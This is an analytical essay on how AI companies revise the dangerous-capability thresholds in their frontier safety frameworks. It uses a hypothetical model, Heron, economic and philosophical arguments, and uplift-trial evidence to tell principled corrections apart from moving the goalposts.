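# Principled revision versus goalpost-moving in AI capability thresholds

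## Capability thresholds and the ways they change

A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability in an AI model at which the developer says specific duties begin. The ability might be helping an amateur make a biological weapon, or carrying out a cyberattack without human direction. The duties might include stronger protection against theft and misuse of the model, or a halt to training. Developers publish their thresholds in policies called frontier safety frameworks, where "frontier" refers to the most capable models of the day. The same company usually writes the threshold, tests its own models against it, decides whether a model has crossed it, and can rewrite it. A rewrite can correct a mistake, but it can also spare the company a duty that was about to take effect, which critics call moving the goalposts.

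*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024) names three companies that had published detailed frameworks early on. Anthropic put its Responsible Scaling Policy into effect on 19 September 2023, OpenAI issued a "beta" Preparedness Framework on 18 December 2023, and Google DeepMind announced its Frontier Safety Framework on 17 May 2024. All three presented their frameworks as open to revision. Anthropic (2023) wrote that its framework "will evolve over time" and compared the work to building an airplane in flight. OpenAI (2023) called its text a living document and its estimates of the risk levels "speculative". Dragan, King and Dafoe (2024), in *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework*, described Google DeepMind's version as exploratory and expected it to change significantly.

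Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI have all revised their safety frameworks. Anthropic's version list (2026) had eight entries by May 2026. The commentary *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* counts the version published in April 2026 as that company's fourth. OpenAI replaced its beta in April 2025, and Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August 2026 that another rewrite was under way. The companies said from the start that they would revise their frameworks, so a revision does not by itself break a promise.

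### From threat to duty

A threshold has four working parts: a threat model, a written line, tests with a decision rule, and the duties that follow a crossing.

The threat model is an account of who could cause which harm with an AI model, and by what steps. The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets five criteria that a risk must meet before the company tracks it closely. There must be a plausible path from the ability to the harm, and tests must be able to measure the ability. The harm must be severe, which OpenAI defines as thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It must also be a harm that nobody could already cause with older tools, and it must either strike at once or be impossible to remedy. Everything later depends on the threat model. For example, if would-be attackers are held back mainly by a lack of laboratory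 skill, a test of what a model knows about pathogens may measure the wrong thing.

The developer derives a written threshold from the threat model. Dragan and colleagues describe tracing the paths to severe harm and then identifying the minimum capability a model would need to play a part in it. Google DeepMind calls the resulting thresholds Critical Capability Levels. OpenAI uses two levels, High and Critical. A model reaches High in biology and chemistry if it can give "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to a novice, someone with only a basic technical background, in creating a known threat.

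That wording refers to uplift, which is how much a model improves a person's chance of completing a harmful task compared with other available means. Any claim about uplift needs a baseline, and the companies chose different ones. OpenAI measures against the tools available in 2021. Anthropic, in its first policy, measured against the search engines and textbooks of the day, and noted that a model might later drop to a lower risk level if defences improved or dangerous information spread. Unlike a baseline fixed in 2021, one that moves can make a threshold harder to cross even if the policy's text stays the same.

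Some capability thresholds are numerical. Anthropic at first defined early signs of autonomous self-replication as a 50% success rate on a listed set of tasks. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025) says a threshold should be reasonably convenient to measure, correspond strongly to the threat, and let experts agree on whether a result exceeds it. These requirements are in tension. Experts will seldom disagree about whether a model scored 50%, but they may well disagree about whether the tasks represent the danger. A threshold such as "meaningful assistance" describes the harm more directly, but leaves experts much more to dispute about what counts as "meaningful".

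Nobody can safely test whether a model would help a real attacker, so developers use substitute tests. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes tasks in which the model attempts steps in the threat model, and human uplift trials, which measure how well people carry out a difficult or dangerous task with the system's help. The results depend heavily on elicitation, the use of prompting, tools or training to bring out a model's full ability. If a model refuses dangerous questions, the test will underestimate its ability, so OpenAI commits to testing a version that almost never refuses. It also treats any single result as a lower bound on the model's ability, because someone may later find a better elicitation technique.

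The tests also have to come early enough. Anthropic set its first alarms below the level of real concern by a factor of six in "effective compute", roughly the computing power used in training, adjusted for better methods. The company would test again at every fourfold increase, so a model that fell just short of triggering the alarm at one test would still be below the level of real concern at the next. A developer that stretched the interval to eightfold would lose that assurance, even though the level of concern had not changed.

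A decision rule then determines whether the results mean a model has crossed the threshold. OpenAI sets some scores in advance that suggest it has, but a high score alone is not enough. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders, weighs those scores along with everything else it knows, including how sound the tests were. The group can decide that the model has or has not crossed the threshold, or ask for deeper research.

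Decision rules differ most in how they treat doubt. Under a rule-out standard, duties begin unless the developer can show that the model is below the threshold, while under a rule-in standard they begin only once someone has shown that it is above. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in its upcoming Astra model. The same finding would not have triggered any duties under a rule-in standard. It therefore helps to distinguish the written threshold, as worded in the policy, from the threshold in practice, which is the level of capability at which a model would be judged to have crossed it under the tests and decision rule.

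Finally, each framework sets out the duties that follow when a model reaches a threshold. OpenAI requires stricter security at the High level in biology, and safeguards against misuse before any outside release. At the Critical level, it promises to halt further development until it has specified safeguards adequate to that level. Anthropic grouped its duties into AI Safety Levels, loosely modelled on the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous organisms, and committed to pause whenever its ability to build models outran its ability to meet the next level's requirements. The first version of Google DeepMind's framework was less demanding. Dragan and colleagues described a mitigation plan that should take into account the overall balance of benefits and risks.

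### Five routes to the same delay

A developer can change the threshold's wording, the tests, the decision rule, the duties, or the range of models and risks that the framework covers. A hypothetical example shows how each change can delay the same duty.

Suppose a developer wants to release a model named Heron next month. Under the developer's framework, a model crosses the capability threshold if it can significantly help a person with basic biology training make a known biological weapon. The developer tests Heron, with full elicitation, on 100 questions about laboratory problems. A score of 60 or higher raises an alarm, and duties then apply unless a review panel can show that the model is below the threshold. The main duty is to delay release until outside experts have tried and failed to break the safeguards against misuse, which will take four months. Heron scores 64, and a small trial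 with volunteers is inconclusive, so the panel cannot show that Heron is below the threshold. The current framework therefore requires the developer to delay the release.

The developer changes the threshold's wording to require significant help "at every stage" of making and releasing the weapon. Heron is good at planning and laboratory work but poor at the other stages, so it now falls below the threshold. Its score of 64 is still accurate but no longer determines whether it crosses the threshold. Real frameworks also change their wording for stated reasons. Anthropic revised its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons in May 2026, saying that the new text better tracked the threat.

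Changing the tests can raise a threshold in practice even if the written threshold stays the same. If the developer swaps in a harder set of questions, or runs the old set without the extra training and careful prompting, Heron scores 51. That is below the threshold, so the panel never meets.

Heron's 64 is unchanged, but the developer switches the *decision rule* from rule-out to rule-in and now asks the panel for proof that the model is above the line. The volunteer trial was inconclusive, so the panel has no proof and the duty does not begin. This switch matters most when the evidence is unclear, which is likely for a model close to the line.

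*Duties.* Everybody agrees that Heron has crossed the threshold, but the developer has meanwhile replaced the trial by outside experts with a requirement for safeguards that it judges "appropriate", which its existing filter meets. Narrowing a duty can have a similar effect. In May 2025, Anthropic changed one of its security standards so that it no longer had to protect against sophisticated insiders.

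*Coverage.* Heron is an upgrade of an older model that once tested below the threshold. The developer amends the framework to cover only models trained from scratch, so Heron needs no test. Dropping biology from the list of covered risks would have the same effect. Developers do add and remove risks. In April 2025, OpenAI moved persuasion out of its framework and into other company policies. Five months later, *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) announced that Google DeepMind was adding a level for harmful manipulation.

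Each of these changes lets Heron be released next month, but some may not be visible in the policy's text. A redline, a copy of the policy that marks every altered word, would show the new wording, the weaker duty and the narrower coverage. It would show the new decision rule only if the policy had included the old one. It might not show the easier test, since a framework can name an ability without listing the questions used to test it. A changelog, which lists what changed between versions and why, has the same limits if it covers only the policy's text.

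### What the charge of goalpost-moving claims

Loosening a threshold makes duties begin later or demand less, and tightening it does the reverse. Anyone who can compare the old arrangement with the new can usually tell which has happened. Accusing a developer of goalpost-moving also means claiming that it loosened the threshold because a model was near or past it and the duty was unwelcome. Dates can support or weaken the claim about timing. Motive is harder to establish, because the people who made the change may have had several reasons at once, and a convenient reason can also be sincere. One can ask whether the developer would have made the same change if no model had been near the threshold.

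Each of Heron's five changes could pass that test if the facts were different. If the 100 questions had leaked into Heron's training data, its score of 64 would reflect memory more than ability, and a careful developer would replace the questions whatever the release date. Or biosecurity experts might have concluded, from evidence unrelated to Heron, that helping a novice with some stages adds little danger if the novice is bound to fail at another.

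The companies foresaw some justified loosenings and wrote conditions for them. Under Anthropic's first policy, if a test raised an alarm before the next level's security was in place, the company had to pause training and carry out a thorough analysis. If the analysis showed that the tests had been too cautious and confirmed that the model was not close to the danger, the company could build new tests. Before resuming training, it had to amend the policy with the approval of its board of directors. The policy also allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions substantially in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that it was heading for catastrophe, after consulting governments.

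Rivals' behaviour is a more contested ground for revision. Anthropic at first refused to count other companies' language models in its baseline, reasoning that a rival's dangerous model does not make one's own acceptable. In 2025, OpenAI allowed itself to adjust its safeguards if another developer released a highly capable system without comparable protection. The adjustment must not meaningfully increase overall risk, OpenAI must acknowledge it publicly, and its safeguards must stay stronger than the rival's. When a company writes down its grounds for revision beforehand, outsiders can judge a later loosening against them, but this is a weaker check if the company alone decides whether the conditions have been met.

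A developer can tighten a threshold just for show. Heron's developer might add a strict new threshold for an ability that no model will have for years, or lower the alarm from 60 to 55 after finishing the four months of safeguard work, when a lower alarm would no longer delay the release. If it announced either change in the same post as the softer rule for biology, it could truthfully describe the framework as stricter in the headline and still ship Heron on time.

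## Why thresholds need revising and why late revisions arouse suspicion

### Early thresholds were guesses

Language models were "essentially chat interfaces" when Anthropic wrote its first thresholds in September 2023. By February 2026, when Anthropic explained why it was rewriting its policy, models could browse the web, run code and take a series of actions on their own. The company had deliberately left its higher safety levels largely undefined, hoping to fill them in once it better understood the models they would apply to, so the policy could not be finished without revision.

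Tests can also stop indicating whether a model is dangerous. A set of questions about pathogens is a useful warning only as long as harmless models mostly fail it. Anthropic reported that its models now passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, though passing did not show that the risk was high. The company supported an extensive laboratory trial to learn more, but the results were ambiguous. Such trials also take so long that more powerful models are available before they finish.

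If a threshold is too low, the developer spends months guarding against a harm the model cannot cause, which takes staff away from other work. A threshold that is too high lets the developer release a dangerous model and still truthfully claim to have followed its policy. The duties attached to a threshold can also be wrong. Anthropic pointed to a report by the research organisation RAND, which described the security needed to stop the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible". *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, argues that it is better for a company to be honest about such limits than to keep a commitment it will not follow in practice.

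Critics of late revisions can accept all of this. They worry about promises that become burdensome when they fall due, a problem economists have studied since the 1970s.

### A promise that becomes expensive

*Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) gives the example of a flood plain. A government would prefer that nobody build houses there, so it wants people to believe it will never pay for flood protection. But once the houses are built, its best option is to protect them. People expect this, so they build, and the government pays for dams it wanted to avoid.

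The problem arises because people decide whether to build houses by predicting what the government will later do about dams. By the time the government decides, the houses already exist and it is too late to discourage the builders. Economists call this time inconsistency, meaning that the plan that was best in advance is no longer the best choice when the time comes to carry it out. Kydland and Prescott point out that this happens even when a policymaker weighs every future effect of each decision.

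The developer of Heron, the hypothetical model that scored 64 on its biology test, can run into this problem even when acting sincerely. The numbers below are invented.

1. Two years before Heron, the developer promises that any model over the line will wait until outside experts have tested its safeguards. If people believe the promise, it is worth 10 to the company, because good researchers join and lawmakers see less need for strict rules. The four-month wait will cost 6. The company expects to come out 4 ahead and means to keep its word.
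2. Heron arrives. The researchers have joined and the lawmakers have moved on, so the company already has the 10. Keeping the promise now costs 6, while loosening the threshold costs 2 in bad publicity. Loosening is cheaper.
3. Outsiders can do the same sum two years earlier. If they do, they never believe the promise, and the company never gets the 10.

So the company is worse off because it can rewrite its own policy. If it could commit to keeping the policy, it would gain 4 instead of nothing.

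Kydland and Prescott show that the conflict disappears if the later choice doesn't affect what other people do beforehand, or if what they do doesn't affect the outcome. Neither condition fits safety frameworks very well. Anthropic wanted its policy to influence other people's decisions. It hoped that rivals would adopt similar policies and that lawmakers would draw on them, and it reports that both happened to some extent.

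A developer need not be greedy to face this problem either. Stokey (2003), in *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years*, notes that it is easy to see why a greedy despot's subjects complain, and that Kydland and Prescott found the more surprising case, in which everybody has the same preferences. A developer that cared only about safety could still reason, just before a release, that its rivals will go ahead anyway and that its own delay will achieve little. According to Williams and Freund, Anthropic defended its 2026 revision similarly, arguing that less responsible companies could take the lead if it slowed down alone. That may well be true, but a developer with close rivals can make the same argument every time it has to meet a commitment. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) goes further and argues that even well-intentioned companies cannot credibly promise to maintain safety standards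 without outside enforcement.

Developers do not always give in to the temptation. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) records that several of them applied stronger safeguards in 2025 because they could not rule out that new models had crossed a threshold. In the terms of the Heron example, they probably lost less by keeping the promise than they would have by breaking it. Anthropic says that it could implement its own safeguards at reasonable cost. Keeping its pledge to pause could have been far more expensive, and *Silent Revision* (2026), which traces changes in developers' commitments, shows that Anthropic replaced that pledge with one to "act promptly to reduce interim risk". This record is consistent with a company keeping its cheap promises and rewriting its expensive ones, but also with a company that had come to think the pause was a mistake.

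Kydland and Prescott's argument may not fully apply to AI developers, because it assumes a policymaker who already understands how the world works, and AI developers are still finding out. A footnote in their paper deals with uncertainty by letting the plan depend on what people later observe. Heron's developer could write today that it will raise the threshold if a particular trial shows that novices gain nothing from a model at that level. This helps only with discoveries that the developer can describe in advance, and many of the surprises so far could not have been described that way.

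### Redefinition and drift

A developer that loosens a threshold late will usually have a reason. In *Science and Pseudoscience*, the philosopher of science Lakatos (1973) offers a way to judge explanations given after the event. He observed that scientists rarely abandon a theory because a fact contradicts it. They keep its central claims and adjust the assumptions around them. If a planet strays from its expected path, a Newtonian may propose that an unknown planet is pulling on it. This proposal rescues the theory, but it also predicts where astronomers should find the unknown planet. Lakatos called a line of research progressive if it led to new predictions that came true, and degenerating if its adjustments only accommodated facts already known.

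Heron's score of 64 counts against the claim that Heron is safe to release. If the developer replies that the test questions had leaked into the training data, anyone with fresh questions of the same difficulty can check, because Heron should do much worse on them. The developer might instead rewrite the threshold to require help "at every stage" of making a weapon. If the only result is that Heron now falls below the threshold, nobody has learned anything about the danger. The developer could do better by predicting that novices will still fail at some stage even with Heron's help, and then running a trial to test that prediction.

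Lakatos had earlier studied the same move in mathematics. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* describes an old conjecture that, for any solid with flat faces, the number of corners minus the number of edges plus the number of faces is two. A cube has 8 corners, 12 edges and 6 faces, and 8 − 12 + 6 = 2. A picture frame breaks the rule, so a defender of the conjecture might restrict it to solids without holes. This removes the counterexample, but the conjecture now covers fewer solids. With enough restrictions, it covers only the solids for which the answer is two, which makes it true by definition. Similarly, a developer that redefined "dangerous" after every test could end up with a threshold that no released model ever crosses.

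Something similar happened with the space shuttle's engines. The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the commission that investigated the 1986 loss of the shuttle *Challenger* and its crew of seven, described the case in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*. The US aviation regulator treated a crack in a turbine blade as a failure. After cracks turned up in many of the shuttle's blades, defenders of the engine proposed counting only blades that had broken completely. "With this definition no engine has yet failed," Feynman wrote. He allowed that the defenders might be right, since inspectors could replace a cracked blade before it broke, but he asked how anyone knew that cracks always grew slowly enough.

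Lakatos's test has limits here. He warned against quick verdicts, because a struggling theory can recover after decades, and he thought it honest to keep defending one as long as the record stayed public. A release decision cannot wait that long. A threshold also includes a judgement about how much risk is acceptable, which no experiment can settle.

Standards can slip even when nobody is looking for an excuse. The sociologist Diane Vaughan expected to find misconduct behind the *Challenger* launch, but according to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, she found that NASA had a clear decision-making procedure and consistently followed it. Hot gas had been eroding the rubber O-rings that sealed the joints of the booster rockets, and the design did not allow for this erosion. Engineers examined the damage, made a repair and judged the next flight safe. Vaughan's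 *System Effects* describes how each safe return strengthened the belief that they understood the problem, until erosion no longer seemed like a warning. She calls this the normalization of deviance. A formal review before every launch failed to stop it, because the reviewers depended on the project teams for information.

NASA's managers put the chance of losing a shuttle on any given launch at about 1 in 100,000. The shuttle had flown 24 times without a loss before the *Challenger* disaster, but a run of 24 safe launches would happen about 38% of the time even if every launch carried a 1 in 25 chance of disaster.

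An AI developer could drift in the same way. It might skip a retest because an upgrade looks minor, see nothing bad happen, and treat skipping the retest as normal by the next upgrade. A few months without incident after a release are also weaker evidence of safety than a safe shuttle landing, because a shuttle flight ends within days, while someone who wants to misuse a model may take years. Someone who compares each version of a policy only with the previous one may see only small, reasonable steps, so it is worth also comparing each version with the first.

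### What the timing of a revision reveals

Suppose an observer knows only that a developer loosened a threshold shortly before one of its models would have crossed it. Here, an evasive developer is one that loosens thresholds to escape the duties attached to them, and a well-motivated developer is one that loosens them only to correct mistakes. By Bayes' rule, the observer's new odds that the developer is evasive equal the starting odds multiplied by the rate at which evasive developers loosen a threshold this late, divided by the rate at which well-motivated ones do. All the rates in the table are invented, and the starting odds are even.

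| What the observer sees | Well-motivated developers | Evasive developers | Odds of evasion afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| A loosening near a crossing | 10% | 40% | 4 to 1 |
| A loosening announced well before any crossing | 30% | 15% | 1 to 2 |
| A loosening near a crossing, if that is where honest developers learn most | 30% | 40% | 4 to 3 |

In the first row, the probability of evasion rises from 50% to 80%. The result depends heavily on the starting probability. An observer who thought only 20% of developers were evasive would reach 50% on the same evidence, which is reason to investigate the developer but not to condemn it.

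A revision announced well before any model crosses the threshold suggests a better motive, and the probability of evasion falls to 33%. An evasive developer has little to gain from loosening a threshold that none of its models is near, while a well-motivated one corrects mistakes whenever it finds them. But if evasive developers catch on and start loosening thresholds early as often as well-motivated ones do, 30% of the time, observers can't infer anything about motive from an early revision. Announcing it early still gives outsiders time to object before a release depends on the revised threshold.

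The 10% in the first row is the least reliable number in the example, because models close to a threshold also provide the best evidence about it. A developer cannot learn much about how an almost-dangerous model helps a novice until it has such a model to test, so a well-motivated developer may make many of its honest revisions when they look most suspicious. The third row allows for this, and the probability of evasion drops to 57%, which is too low to infer evasion from timing alone.

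The direction of late revisions is weak evidence of a developer's motives. Developers who revise late because they learn late should sometimes learn bad news and tighten a threshold near a crossing. If half of a well-motivated developer's late revisions are loosenings, against nine in ten of an evasive one's, and each revision is independent, then three loosenings in a row multiply the odds of evasion by almost six. But a developer that deliberately started with very cautious thresholds would also have good reasons to loosen more often than it tightened.

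To judge a revision, an observer needs the developer's stated reason and the evidence behind it, as well as the timing. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found that some companies had weakened their commitments without clear justification, which leaves outsiders with little besides the timing to judge by.

It can be hard to tell how near a crossing was when a policy was revised. In February 2026, Anthropic said it was restructuring its policy before reaching the higher levels, which would put the revision in the second row. In the same announcement, it said that some models had clearly approached its thresholds and that it had been unsure whether they had passed them, though it had applied the relevant safeguards in those cases. An observer who took this to mean that a crossing was near would use the first row, and with these invented rates the odds of evasion would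 be eight times as high.

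## Evidence that would justify moving a threshold

A developer that loosens a threshold just before a release needs a reason that would persuade someone who did not know a release was near. Capability thresholds are part of what Karnofsky (2024) calls if-then commitments: if a model has capability X, then risk mitigations Y must be in place. Only evidence about danger can show that the threshold (the "if") is in the wrong place, while better safeguards or higher costs can be reasons to change the required mitigations (the "then").

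*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) describes how a developer could set a capability threshold. The developer would first decide how much risk is acceptable, counting both the likelihood and the severity of harm, and then use its threat model to find the capability level at which the risk becomes too high. A mistake in either step puts the threshold in the wrong place. Even a careful developer will get only an approximate answer, because the danger also depends on how many people want to cause harm, how competent they are and how well society has prepared.

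### What the main kinds of evidence can show

The best evidence about a threshold for novices would come from telling determined people without special expertise to make and release a real weapon, some with an AI model's help and some without. The Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) describes this hypothetical experiment, which nobody can run.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a safer controlled uplift study. Over eight weeks in 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience attempted five tasks that model the work of building a virus from its genetic sequence. Half could use the internet, and the other half could also use the leading AI models with their safety filters off. Of the 77 people with AI, 4 completed the three core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it.

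These figures would not prove a developer's claim that AI gives novices no uplift, because so few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues calculate that it had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, so it would miss an effect of that size about 64% of the time. If AI made no difference, the trial would find no effect about 95% of the time. The null result therefore favours "no difference" over "doubling" by a factor of 95/64, or about 1.5. Someone who had thought the two equally likely should now put "no difference" at about 60%.

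When a developer wants to raise a threshold, the upper end of a trial's range matters more than the middle. After pooling all five tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made novices about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. This is somewhat reassuring if the danger begins when novices' success rate triples, but not if it begins when the rate doubles.

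Trial results also become outdated as models improve and people get better at using them. Of the participants with AI, 40% never showed it a picture of their work, and Hong and colleagues caution against treating their results as a worst-case estimate. A developer could use these results to argue that a model from mid-2025 had not crossed its threshold. To justify moving the threshold, the developer would have to show that novices still fail with help from any model at that level of ability.

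An experiment can test the threat model before a dangerous AI model exists. As the Carnegie Endowment piece explains, a human expert can play the future AI and advise novices by chat, while a control group works alone. If the advised novices still fail, a model that only matches the expert probably adds little danger, and a threshold based on expert advice may be too low. The experiment also shows where people get stuck. A threat model can also become outdated, for example if controls on DNA synthesis stop novices from getting materials that advice cannot replace. Such a correction justifies moving the threshold only for the path it concerns, so evidence that novices cannot obtain DNA would not justify moving it for trained biologists who can.

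Developers may also argue that a test score is a poor proxy for harm. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks (2026)* found that AI raised novices' accuracy on computer-based biology problems from about 5% to over 17%. This gain is much clearer than the one Hong and colleagues saw in the laboratory, though the comparison is rough because the studies used different tasks. Hong and colleagues suggest two explanations for the gap between test scores and laboratory work. Novices may be unable to recognise a wrong answer, in which case the scores exaggerate the danger. They may also not have used the models effectively, in which case the danger is real and will grow as they practise.

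If a developer proves that a test does not track harm, it has a reason to replace the test but not to raise the threshold. A developer that drops the test because harmless models also pass it, without replacing it with a harder one, is treating uncertainty about whether a model is dangerous as proof that the model is safe.

An incident is much better evidence for tightening a threshold than a lack of incidents is for loosening one. A single attack in which a model supplied the missing step would show that a path to harm is open, but a period without attacks, like the space shuttle's run of safe launches, is weak evidence that no such path exists. Koessler and colleagues recommend collecting data on near misses and small-scale harm, which should be more common than catastrophes. An incident doesn't justify every change that follows it. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety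 rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that the rewrite came after both the breach and a point when OpenAI's Astra model neared a critical cyber threshold. Each change in the new framework therefore needs to be tied separately to what went wrong.

The last ground is unclear wording. Anthropic had a threshold for AI that could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Readers could take this to mean doubling the rate of AI progress or doubling researchers' productivity. In April 2026 the company specified that it meant the rate of progress, and said that this did not significantly change the policy. But *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (Anthropic, 2026) notes that doubling researchers' productivity does not necessarily double progress, so the chosen reading is probably harder to reach. A developer can reasonably settle on one reading of an ambiguous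 threshold, but the ambiguity does not justify choosing the more lenient one. Earlier test plans and decisions would be a better basis for the choice, because they can show which reading the developer used when the choice had no consequences.

A real clarification should also leave experts less to disagree about. *Silent Revision* describes how Google DeepMind removed the example of a twofold acceleration and the 2020–2024 baseline from a threshold while announcing that it had "sharpened" its capability levels. The new wording, "substantially accelerating from historical rates", leaves more room for disagreement than the old text did.

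### Better safeguards and higher costs

Suppose the developer of Heron, the hypothetical model that scored 64 when the alarm was set at 60, builds a filter that blocks 99% of dangerous requests. The filter may be a good reason to shorten the four months of outside testing, but it is not a reason to raise the alarm to 70, because Heron can still do everything it could do before. The filter might fail, or someone might steal the model and run it without the filter. Raising the alarm would also put Heron below the threshold, so the developer would no longer have a duty to keep the filter.

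Defences outside the company, unlike its own, can be grounds for correcting the threat model. If every DNA supplier screened its orders, a given level of ability would lead to less harm whichever model an attacker used, and no AI developer could switch the screening off to save money. That could justify a higher threshold for as long as the screening worked.

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy lists its thresholds, its own plans and its recommendations for the industry in separate columns, which makes it easier to see whether a revision changes a threshold (the "if") or the response to it (the "then"). One threshold covers AI systems that people rely on heavily and that have extensive access to sensitive assets. Because this threshold depends partly on how a system is used, a developer could bring a system back below it by restricting the system's access, without changing the policy.

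Commercial cost is not evidence about danger. Waiting four months costs Heron's developer the same amount whether Heron is harmless or could help kill thousands of people, so the cost can't show which is true. Constantin puts the computing overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20%. That figure matters for deciding whether the monitoring is worthwhile, but it isn't evidence about Astra's ability to carry out a cyberattack.

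Cost can still affect how much risk to accept, and Koessler and colleagues describe two ways to account for it. A regulator can accept more risk where reducing it is expensive. Or it can set a ceiling that applies whatever the cost, and require companies below the ceiling to keep reducing risk until the cost of doing more would be "grossly disproportionate" to the benefit. Britain's nuclear industry uses the second approach. Koessler and colleagues would ideally leave such choices to regulators, because the harm falls mostly on people outside the company. A developer that loosens its threshold to save money should at least admit that it is accepting more risk, rather than claim that the danger has shrunk.

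### Why loosening needs stronger evidence

Some loosenings will turn out to be mistakes, so a developer has to decide how sure it needs to be. Let B be the benefit of loosening a threshold if the models it frees are harmless, and H the harm if they are dangerous. Let p be the chance that they are dangerous, which is the chance that loosening is wrong. Compared with leaving the threshold alone, the expected result of loosening is

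(1 − p) × B − p × H.

Loosening a threshold has positive expected value only when p, the chance that loosening is a mistake, is below B/(B + H), where B is the benefit if loosening is right and H is the harm if it is wrong. If B is 1 and H is 99, p must be below 1%.

Tightening a threshold prevents H if the models are dangerous and gives up B if they are harmless, so it is worthwhile whenever the chance of danger is above the same 1%. Someone who thinks there is a 20% chance of danger already has enough reason to tighten. To justify loosening, they would need evidence strong enough to bring 20% down to 1%, which means cutting the odds of danger from 1 to 4 to 1 to 99, a factor of about 25. If the danger were a doubling of novices' odds of success, this would take about eight independent trials like the one by Hong and colleagues, all with null results. The imbalance depends on starting with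 real doubt. Someone already 99.9% sure that the models are harmless would need new evidence to justify tightening, not loosening.

Under this rule, a disaster that kills ten times as many people counts as ten times as bad, so the acceptable chance of it falls roughly tenfold. Some regulators would be stricter. Koessler and colleagues describe how the Dutch nuclear industry lowers the acceptable chance a hundredfold for every tenfold increase in deaths.

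The rule becomes more lenient if an overly strict threshold also makes the world less safe, whether by diverting staff or, as Anthropic argued in 2026, by letting less careful rivals take the lead. According to Williams and Freund, Anthropic also rewrote its policy because it had an incentive not to declare that a threshold had been crossed, since a crossing could require very burdensome measures or even a pause. That incentive could hide the real level of risk. The table adds invented numbers for these drawbacks.

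| Assumption | Gain if loosening is right | Loss if it is wrong | Loosening pays if the chance of being wrong is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the original benefit and harm count | 1 | 99 | 1% |
| The strict threshold also does 10 units of damage to safety if the models are harmless | 11 | 99 | 10% |
| A rival would cause the same harm anyway four times in five | 1 | 19.8 | 5% |
| Both of the above | 11 | 19.8 | 36% |

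The acceptable chance of error rises from 1% to 36% with no new facts about the model. People who agree about what Heron can do may therefore disagree about whether to loosen its threshold, and the company that benefits from the larger figure usually estimates the inputs. Koessler and colleagues argue that setting an acceptable level of risk in advance makes it harder to rationalise a convenient answer later, but gives companies more incentive to produce low risk estimates. One remedy they propose is to split the estimate among assessors, so that one person judges how much a model helps with acquiring a weapon and another judges how much it helps with releasing it.

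The assumption about rivals needs particular care. If every company subtracts the harm its competitors would cause anyway, all of them can release dangerous models while each claims it added little harm. Koessler and colleagues warn about this, and *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) notes that AI developers use differing baselines, while most mature safety-critical industries use a stable one.

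### Seven questions for judging a revision

The following questions apply to any revision, but they matter most when a developer loosens a threshold. A developer can satisfy each one superficially, so they work better together than alone.

1. *Is the evidence new?* If the developer had the same evidence when it wrote the threshold, something else probably changed its mind. But people sometimes notice an old mistake late, and this question would count an honest correction against them. A developer can also manufacture novelty by paying for a trial too small to find anything and citing the null result.

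2. *Is the evidence independent of the result for the model in hand?* Hong and colleagues cut the amount of virus that counted as success to a fifth of the original figure after their trial had ended, but before they knew which participants had used AI. A developer that checks for leaked test questions only when a score is too high will find only the errors that help it. Applied strictly, though, this question would throw out some of the best evidence, since a model close to the threshold can teach a developer things that weaker models can't. A company can fake independence by asking five outside experts for their opinion after seeing the score and publishing the one it likes.

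3. *Does the evidence bear on the threat model?* It should change the estimate for at least one step between the model's ability and the harm. Heron's poor performance on a law exam is irrelevant, while a trial showing that novices fail even with its help is not. The weakness here is that evidence can be relevant to one path and leave three others untouched. The developer can also rewrite the threat model first, so that whatever Heron happens to be bad at becomes an essential step.

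4. *Would the same reasoning have been accepted for a tightening?* In the trial by Hong and colleagues, 69% of the people with AI succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% of those without it, a difference just short of statistical significance. A developer that would dismiss this as too weak to lower a threshold shouldn't raise one because of the equally uncertain result for the core tasks. Equal treatment is only a minimum, since loosening needs stronger evidence when the possible harm is much larger than the benefit. A developer can fake even-handedness by using the same reasoning to tighten a distant threshold.

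5. *Does the duty survive in some form?* If only the threshold's wording was wrong, the developer should still have to protect against the danger it was meant to catch. A duty can survive on paper without binding anyone. Williams and Freund note that security strong enough to stop state-level thieves now appears only among Anthropic's recommendations for the whole industry. On the other hand, if the threat itself turns out to be imaginary, the duty ought to disappear, and this question would wrongly count that as evasion.

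6. *Was the reason published before the decision?* Early publication gives outsiders time to object. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* quotes one developer's policy, which allows for a change if public evidence emerges that models beyond its thresholds can spread freely without significant catastrophic risk. The change would need the board's approval and advice from outside experts. This names the kind of evidence in advance, but not how much would be enough. A reason can be early and still be wrong, and some evidence about weapons is too dangerous to publish. The easiest way to comply in form is to announce that "our understanding of the risks is evolving", which will fit any later change.

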